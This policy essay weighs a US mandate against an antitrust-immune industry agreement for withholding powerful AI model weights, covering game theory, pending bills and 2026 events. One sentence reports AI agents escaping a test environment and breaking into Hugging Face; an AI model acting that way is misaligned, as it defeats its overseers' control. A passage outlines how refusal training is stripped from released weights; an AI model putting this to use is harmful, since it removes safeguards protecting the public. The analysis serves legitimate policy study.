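# Limiting the Release of AI Model Weights: Government Mandate or Antitrust-Immune Industry Agreement

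## Why developers might withhold weights together, and two ways to bring it about

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. Some developers, including Meta and several Chinese companies, have published weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is called open-weight, whether or not the developer also publishes its code and training data. Other developers, such as Anthropic, keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

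The decision whether to publish a model's weights matters more as models become more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One response to such models is a release threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability above which developers do not publish weights. A developer that observes a threshold alone achieves little if a rival publishes an equivalent model. The United States could get developers to limit releases together by passing a law that forbids release or sets conditions on it, or by shielding developers from antitrust suits so that they can agree on limits among themselves.

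### What publication changes

A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own servers. Customers send text and get text back, so the company can screen requests, close accounts, correct faults and withdraw the model. The US government made use of that control in 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, then restored access. OpenAI split its GPT-5.6 model into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it.

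No one can recall model weights once they are published, because anyone who has downloaded the files can run the model without further contact with the developer. In March 2023, someone posted a link to the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A court or regulator can slow the spread by ordering a website to stop hosting a file, but it cannot delete the copies on private hard drives, least of all abroad. A developer that delays release can still publish later, but it cannot withdraw the weights if it discovers a dangerous capability after publishing them. Any rule about weights therefore has to take effect before release.

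Publishing the weights also weakens a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs on the company's servers that check what goes in and out, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others are trained into the model. Developers show it many examples of refusing harmful requests, which changes its behaviour but leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can reverse this by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. They can also find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal and delete it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the user then has to supply the missing knowledge, but it is no guarantee. A sensible release threshold would measure what a model can do after its refusals have been removed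 and give little weight to refusals in testing.

### The problem of acting alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model above the threshold and must decide whether to publish its weights. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), with A's payoff first.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A publishes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

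If both withhold, they avoid the danger and neither loses ground to the other. If only A withholds, the dangerous model circulates anyway and B gains the users and the prestige. A does best to withhold if B withholds (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and to publish if B publishes (1 rather than 0). Both withholding and both publishing are therefore stable outcomes. Publishing is worse for both, but neither developer gains by being the first to withhold.

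A's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B withholding. Withholding is worth 3*p* to A, and publishing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should withhold only if *p* is above one half. Withholding is much harder to justify when there are more developers, because a single publication makes the weights available worldwide. With five rivals who decide independently, A needs the chance that all five withhold to exceed one half, so each must be about 87% likely to withhold.

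Game theorists call this an assurance game. Axios instead describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which is worse. If the payoff for publishing alone were 4 instead of 2, each developer would do better by publishing, whatever the other did. Assurance would then not be enough, and only a penalty for publishing would hold the arrangement together. It is hard to know which game the developers are in. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Nicholas Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause development if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. That fits an assurance game, though a company risks little by saying so. Felstead also recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens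 of thousands of people signed it and no laboratory paused, as would be expected in either game.

The payoffs also differ from firm to firm. A company that only sells access loses nothing by promising to withhold its weights, because it was going to withhold them anyway, but a company that built its following on open-weight models gives up a lot. The second company may well be in a prisoner's dilemma while the first is not.

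### A mandate or an immunized agreement

Under a mandate, Congress or an agency acting for it decides which capabilities are too dangerous, who tests for them, and what penalty developers face if they publish anyway. The rule applies to every developer within reach of US law, whether or not it agrees. The penalty lowers the table's payoff for publishing, so a mandate can work even in a prisoner's dilemma.

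Under an immunized agreement, the developers themselves set the threshold, choose the testers and decide what happens to a member that breaks the agreement. The state's role is to pass a statute that protects the agreement from antitrust suits. No developer has to join, and one that doesn't may publish whatever weights it likes. The agreement mainly assures each member that the others will also withhold their weights, though members can add penalties by contract.

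Anthropic, in a passage Felstead quotes, says that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A limit on releasing weights must specify the same three things. A threshold that makes sense this year may no longer make sense once software vendors have fixed the flaws that a given model can find, so somebody must have the power to lift it, whether public officials under a mandate or competitors under an agreement.

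### The antitrust obstacle

The second route raises an antitrust question because competitors would decide together what not to release. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to keep its weights private does not violate it, even if its rivals happen to decide the same.

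Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a narrower group under the per se rule without hearing the justification. This group includes price fixing and plain agreements to limit output, which the Supreme Court considers so likely to harm competition that a case-by-case inquiry is not worthwhile. Felstead worries that a court could see a joint pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output. A court could see an agreement to withhold weights the same way, since it keeps a product off the market. But withholding weights is a milder restraint, because developers can still build models and sell access to them, so a court might apply the rule of reason instead. Even then, the developers could lose, because only benefits to competition count, and Felstead doubts that a court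 would accept public safety as one.

The penalties are heavy enough to matter at the planning stage. A private plaintiff who wins recovers treble damages, meaning three times the proven loss, so that a loss of $100 million becomes a judgment of $300 million. Several kinds of plaintiff can sue:

- The Department of Justice enforces the Sherman Act, and can bring criminal as well as civil cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct in civil proceedings.
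- State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents.
- Private parties who have suffered a loss, such as customers or rival firms, can sue alone or together in a class action.

With this range of plaintiffs, a friendly administration cannot settle the matter by itself. State attorneys general, as Felstead points out, do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, and neither do private plaintiffs. A safe harbor is a set of conditions under which an agency presumes conduct lawful or undertakes not to challenge it. An article in Lawfare suggests a modest step toward one, with the Justice Department and the FTC issuing guidance that places good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would reassure company lawyers somewhat. Antitrust immunity is stronger because it protects the defined conduct, in full or in part, from the suits themselves. A new grant of immunity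 takes an act of Congress, so the industry agreement would need legislation, as the government mandate would.

The possibility of a suit may be enough to stop cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk may deter even demonstrably beneficial joint work, such as shared safety testing. In an agreement on restraint, firm commitments, verification and consequences for defection would raise each developer's confidence in the others, but Felstead notes in the later article that they are also the best evidence a plaintiff could have that an agreement exists. A mandate avoids this problem because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors.

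### How the question came up in 2026

Most current thinking about joint restraint comes from the political argument of 2026, which was about the pace of AI development. Nobody in that argument was asking for an antitrust waiver to withhold weights.

On June 4 Anthropic warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors, and called for a mechanism that would allow a coordinated worldwide pause in developing frontier models, the most capable models of the day. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On July 28 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

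*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints a letter whose signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The first count was 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. A rough tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. They were a small share of the workforce but included many senior people.

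The statement left open who should do the pacing. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed it, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties. Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed the signatories on August 4 and concluded that AI needs "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

On September 12, Amodei (2026) explicitly raised the antitrust question in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that frontier companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Pacing, he wrote, did not mean halting training or technical progress. He acknowledged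 that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei had in mind a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would have to permit these conversations but not take part in them. Developers would need a broader waiver for a binding agreement on weights, because a plaintiff would challenge the restraint itself.

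Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to give evaluators matching access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed too. Altman soon disagreed with Amodei on the legal point. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Four consumers filed a class action on September 18 alleging that the companies had already made an unlawful agreement (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

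President Trump rejected a slowdown on September 13, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He said the government could put up some guardrails but named none, and he made no reported comment on the waiver. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) raised a different objection. He shared Amodei's worry about a commercial race but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

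In September, a White House accord urged similar access for evaluators across the industry. By November, Amodei, the best-known advocate of an antitrust waiver, was also asking for mandates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

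### From pace to weights

A separate dispute that July concerned open weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an open letter defending open models, which Anthropic did not sign. Three days later Anthropic published its own position, in which Amodei warned of misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks but wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Favouring pacing therefore does not necessarily mean supporting limits on weights.

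Some of the argument about pace also applies to weights. Developers still fear losing ground to a less careful rival, and any agreement among competitors still carries antitrust risk. But withholding weights does much less to gain time for safety research, because a developer can train its next model as fast as before. For the same reason, it does nothing about AI systems that build their own successors. President Trump's objection also applies differently, since keeping weights private need not slow American laboratories but could leave the market for downloadable models to Chinese ones, which Axios describes as closing the gap.

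An arrangement to withhold weights differs most from an arrangement to slow down in how it is verified. Checking that a rival has slowed down requires someone inside its offices, which is why Amodei begins with evaluators. When a developer publishes weights, everyone notices within hours. But by then the harm can't be undone, so an arrangement for weights depends less on detecting a breach than on deterring it.

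Several tests bear on which route would do that better. The first two are legal need, meaning whether developers require immunity at all, and coverage, meaning who remains free to publish. Speed and expertise concern how quickly each route could produce a threshold and whether the people setting it would understand the models. Another test is the risk of regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. A related test is accountability, or who answers to the public for a bad decision. The last is durability, which matters because weights stay published for good, so a restraint that lapses after one lawsuit or one election may only delay their release.

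## The case for a government mandate

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the United States regulate frontier AI much as it regulates aircraft. He compared the most capable models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before it carries passengers and can ground the aircraft later. Amodei similarly wants frontier models to have to pass outside tests, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. For model weights, the analogy holds only before release, because officials cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

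Until then, Amodei had argued for weaker rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and a law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei still grants that regulators often lack the information they need and that Congress can take years to act, but he thinks the risks are now definite enough to justify binding rules.

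### Why supporters want a law

A law binds even developers that would never sign an agreement, so developers don't have to guess what their rivals will do. This is true only for developers within reach of US law, so the argument is stronger the larger their share of all capable developers.

A penalty also changes the payoffs in the two-developer table above. Suppose a developer that publishes expects to lose *F* points in penalties. If its rival publishes, the developer gets 1 − *F* by publishing and 0 by withholding. If its rival withholds, it gets 2 − *F* by publishing, or 4 − *F* in the prisoner's dilemma version, and 3 by withholding. In both versions, any *F* above 1 makes withholding the better choice, whatever the rival does. *F* is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. That chance should be high for weights, since everyone can see who has published them, although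 a developer could try to pass off a deliberate release as a leak.

Supporters also want elected officials to make the choice. A release threshold affects people who would have no say in a developers' agreement, such as the hospitals that would face new cyberattacks and the researchers and small firms that build on free models. Members of Congress answer to both groups. Some polling suggests that voters want controls of some kind. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. However, support for a shutdown requirement is weak evidence of what voters think about downloadable models.

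Finally, a mandate removes the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent-control ordinance amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court held that a restraint that a government imposes by itself is not a conspiracy, even though everyone subject to it charges the controlled price. Developers can also lobby together for a mandate, because the Court has held since the 1960s that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to persuade the government to pass a law.

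A mandate protects developers from antitrust liability only for conduct it requires. If Congress set a threshold and the developers agreed among themselves on a stricter one, a plaintiff could challenge their agreement.

### Four kinds of mandate

"Mandate" covers several kinds of law, which differ most in what happens when officials do nothing.

- A ban forbids anyone to publish weights above the threshold. If officials do nothing, the weights stay private until someone changes the rule.
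- A licence requirement lets a developer publish once it has permission. If officials do nothing, the weights again stay private, unless the statute treats silence as approval.
- A testing duty with a power to block makes the developer submit its model for tests, after which it may publish unless officials stop it. If officials do nothing, the weights come out.
- An export control restricts sending the weights abroad and leaves domestic use alone. But a public download is available abroad, so an export control that covered publication would work much like a licence requirement.

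The choice between requiring a licence and giving officials a power to block matters less for a hosted model, because officials who miss a danger can still order the company to withdraw it. Released weights can't be recalled, so officials have only one chance to stop a dangerous release. This favours requiring a licence for models above the threshold, although some harmless models will be delayed whenever the licensing office falls behind.

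A testing requirement without the power to block a release is weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework based on mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Under that framework, CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI fell behind on a model with public weights, copies would spread before it finished its evaluation.

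### How a mandate on weights would work

Four published texts show what the parts of a mandate could look like. Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework alongside Amodei's essay. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes an older Senate bill, S. 2938. In the table below, operations are the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

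| | Anthropic framework | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Computing power worth over $100 million |
| Size of company | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Any size for emergency orders; outside verification only for the very largest | Any size | At least $500 million a year in revenue from the system |
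| Tester | Independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | Private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Department of Energy | None |
| Power to stop a model | An agency, possibly only through a court | Secretary of Commerce | No deployment unless the developer takes part in the programme | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Highest fine | Scaled to global revenue | $10 million a day | $1 million a day | $20 million a day |

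A law that covers developers based only on revenue can miss those that release their weights, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it. Anthropic's framework partly avoids this by counting research spending as an alternative to revenue. The FRONTIER Act has a stricter size test for outside verification, covering only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its emergency orders can reach any developer that has trained a model above the compute trigger.

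**What triggers the rule.** Compute is easy to measure before a model exists. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which it published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

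That model is above the trigger in Anthropic's framework and below the one in the FRONTIER Act. Neither figure measures danger, since developers can reach a given capability with less compute as training methods improve. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute trigger but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall below it over time. For weights, compute works best for selecting which models need testing, with the test results used to determine which of them a developer may publish.

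**Who runs the test.** Anthropic proposes that developers hire evaluators with no financial stake in them. Because companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, it suggests that an agency rate the evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that roughly five frontier laboratories justify a new private industry, and thinks that government testers could be faster and more independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private verifiers and revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

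The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to show that a model's risk is acceptable, meaning that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological or cyber weapon. A developer may discount information that the public can already get elsewhere, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not use this exception to justify publishing dangerous weights just because a rival had already done so.

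The same wording can produce very different results for a hosted model and for public weights. In Anthropic's framework, an evaluator judges a model "as deployed", including its active safeguards. A hosted model may pass because the company screens requests and closes suspicious accounts. Published weights come without those safeguards, so an evaluator who applied the phrase literally would have to judge the model with almost no protections. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators considered a looser standard, under which companies would demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions. A company that publishes weights can take few precautions beyond leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and it is unclear whether a regulator would consider that reasonable.

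**Who decides, and how a developer appeals.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending a model's release on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and rule. The government would bear the burden of proof. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it without limit by making a new finding each time. A developer could challenge only a final order in court, except on constitutional grounds, and filing suit would not suspend the order.

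That last provision matters a great deal for weights, because a case would be pointless if the developer could publish while the case was pending. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests making the agency sue for each remedy, although the agency could impose provisional ones when catastrophe was imminent. Unless Congress designed this safeguard carefully, it would let developers publish before a court ruled. The FRONTIER Act has a different weakness, which is that officials would have to renew an order every 90 days for as long as the model stayed dangerous, and a single gap between orders would be enough for the developer to publish the weights permanently.

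Daily fines are better suited to a company that keeps running a forbidden service than to one that publishes model weights, which takes only minutes. A developer could take the files down the next day and argue that the violation had ended, while copies continued to circulate. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison for wilfully violating an emergency order, is probably a better deterrent. An order would cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

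### The export rule of January 2025

The United States has adopted one rule written specifically for model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, as part of a larger package on advanced chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for those based in the United States or a group of close allies.

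BIS was also concerned about weights that a foreign company might produce on rented American hardware. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* gave exporters a list of warning signs, including a request that a cloud provider help train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered in certain countries.

The rule did not restrict published weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as a control on certain advanced closed-weight models. This was partly because US export regulations have long exempted technology that is freely available to the public. BIS also argued that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence currently outweighed the risks. It observed that the best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones and had used less computing power.

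BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because controlling them would achieve little if anyone could download something better. A developer that published a very powerful model would have loosened the rule for everyone else. This was sensible as export policy but would be a serious flaw in a law meant to limit publication. Still, the rule shows that officials were willing to control weights and to use a compute figure to define which ones. They also said that their reason for exempting open models was temporary, and it gets weaker as open models catch up.

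Exporters never had to comply. The main requirements would have taken effect on May 15, 2025, 120 days after formal publication, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole package and told officials not to enforce it. Commerce argued that the requirements would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the countries that faced tighter limits. It objected to the package as a whole, and most of the argument was about chips.

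Commerce again used its export law powers in June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models. House members called this "a significant new application" of those powers in a letter reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would prevent a repeat by making its own emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

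### The bills in Congress

Most of the recent proposals for mandates are about hosted models. Anthropic's framework covers testing and enforcement in detail but mentions weights only as something for developers to protect from theft and tampering. Its remedies include restricting access to models already in use, which would not affect weights already published. An agency could still keep the weights of further models private by using its power to prohibit their deployment, if a court accepted that publishing weights counts as deployment.

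S. 2938, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, removes that doubt by including the release of an open-source system in its definition of deployment. Before publishing a model above the compute trigger, a developer would have to follow the rules of an Energy Department evaluation programme, though the model would not have to pass the evaluation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Of these bills, S. 2938 comes closest to a rule on releasing weights, but it has not become law.

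The FRONTIER Act also covers the release of weights, though not in a single provision. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, and it lists the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. The developer would have to publish a report on those risks before or at the moment of release, but would not need permission. The government could therefore stop the release only with an emergency order, and if the report came out with the weights, officials might have no time to issue one. Congress could give them time by requiring the report some weeks before release.

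Three members of each party introduced the bill on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral that day.

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it would not cover a developer that only publishes weights. Lieu was thinking of hosted systems when he pressed for passage in August. *AI kill switch bill* (2026), from his office,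 quotes him as worried about "advanced closed-weight models" hacking other companies.

The bill could later come to cover open-weight models, because the Secretary would have to update its definitions every year and, in doing so, consider how developers make their weights available. If that happened, developers of open-weight models could not comply with the shutdown requirement, since nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. The requirement would then amount to a ban on publishing weights. Congress would do better to debate such a ban openly than to leave it to a change in definitions.

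California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, as the *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) recounts, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

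Open weights have had supporters in both the White House and Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the finished version leaves out open-weight models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI companies in early August that they were considering adding them. On September 1 a House subcommittee approved a bill directing the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), an announcement from Representative Evans's office. Any mandate limiting the release of weights would have to overcome this support as well as the general resistance to regulating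 AI.

The Senate came closest to giving the government a general power to block models. When Amodei published his essay in June, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and expected critics to call them self-serving. By September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating something similar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, sets out the terms that Reuters had obtained. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

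The draft would also override state AI laws, which Anthropic's framework accepts only if the federal law is at least as strict as its own strongest proposals. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests. They published no text, so it is unclear whether "release" would include publishing weights. The word would ordinarily cover that, but the reports named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies whose models were advanced enough to qualify, and all three keep the weights of their leading models private.

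*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) cast doubt on whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election.

In July the office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a secure testing environment before deployment. The bill defines those models by what they can do rather than by a fixed compute figure, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The law firm also points out that developers would not need approval or have to fix the problems that testers found. The director of the National Security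 Agency would only offer guidance. A developer could therefore submit a model, learn that it was dangerous and still publish the weights.

In late September, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner intends to keep trying. Such an objection prevents the Senate from passing a bill by unanimous consent but does not defeat it. Warner has little time left, however, because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

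## The case for an agreement protected from antitrust law

An industry agreement also needs an act of Congress, but a simpler one than a mandate does. Congress would only have to decide which agreements to protect from the antitrust laws, and could let developers set the threshold and penalties and choose the tester. Supporters think developers would make these harder decisions sooner than officials could, and with better information.

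### Why leave the decision to developers

Developers learn about dangerous capabilities first because they test their models before release. But each developer sees only its own results, and a developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to know what its rivals have found. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meserole was discussing distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. He testified that the information needed to stop it is spread across many companies, and that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from even discussing how to counter it.

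Developers could also act sooner. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidance to encourage companies to share information about cyberattacks. Congress took another 20 months, until December 2015, to put antitrust protection for this sharing into law. According to Meserole, American models now lead foreign ones by only four to six months, down from 12 to 18. An immunity statute could take as long to pass as a mandate, but once it was in place, developers could respond to each new danger without going back to Congress.

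An agreement is also easy to revise. Within days, members can raise the threshold if software makers repair the flaws that a model can exploit, or lower it if a new test reveals an unexpected danger. The speed depends on their voting rule. If every member has to consent, a single member that wants to publish can block a stricter threshold. A majority vote is faster but lets some competitors restrict what another may release, which is more likely to raise objections in an antitrust case.

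The government, for its part, would need no licensing office and no testers. It would only remove a cost, and the two-developer table above shows why that cost matters. Suppose that joining an agreement exposes a developer to an expected legal cost of *S* points, meaning the damages and fees it might owe multiplied by the chance of owing them. Withholding under the agreement is then worth 3*p* − *S*, while staying out and publishing is worth 1 + *p*. The developer should join only if

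*p* > (1 + *S*) / 2

With no legal risk, *p* has to exceed one half, as before. If *S* is half a point, *p* has to exceed three quarters. With five rivals who decide independently, each must then be about 94% likely to withhold, up from 87% with no legal risk. If *S* is one point or more, a developer should stay out of the agreement however much it trusts the others. Immunity would bring *S* close to zero, but in a prisoner's dilemma the members would still need a penalty for publishing.

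### What developers might agree to do

Felstead's 2025 paper discusses Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's plan for coordinated pauses in AI development, which developers could adapt to the release of weights. Each developer in the agreement would test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would keep the weights private and the others would hold back the weights of similar models. They would study the capability, put precautions in place, and publish the weights only once the model met an agreed safety standard. The original plan also halts training and related research, which an agreement on weights could leave out.

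Alaga and Schuett offer several legal forms for the plan. In the loosest, developers make no commitments and pause only under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in that, but it also gives a developer little assurance about its rivals. In another, developers sign a contract with one another, which Felstead thinks carries considerable antitrust risk. In a third, each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor and promises to pause if its own model or another developer's fails the test. One company's failed test would still restrict the others' output, but Felstead thinks an independent auditor and an objective test would give developers an argument for being judged under the rule of reason.

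Lawyers disagree about how much protection developers need. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If developers do need a statute, Congress can choose among several models that offer very different degrees of protection.

### The research statute

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law to encourage joint research. Companies feared that courts would condemn research ventures between competitors under the per se rule. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, whether the plaintiff sues under federal antitrust law or a similar state law. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC can be liable only for actual damages rather than treble damages. If it wins the suit, it may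 recover its legal fees.

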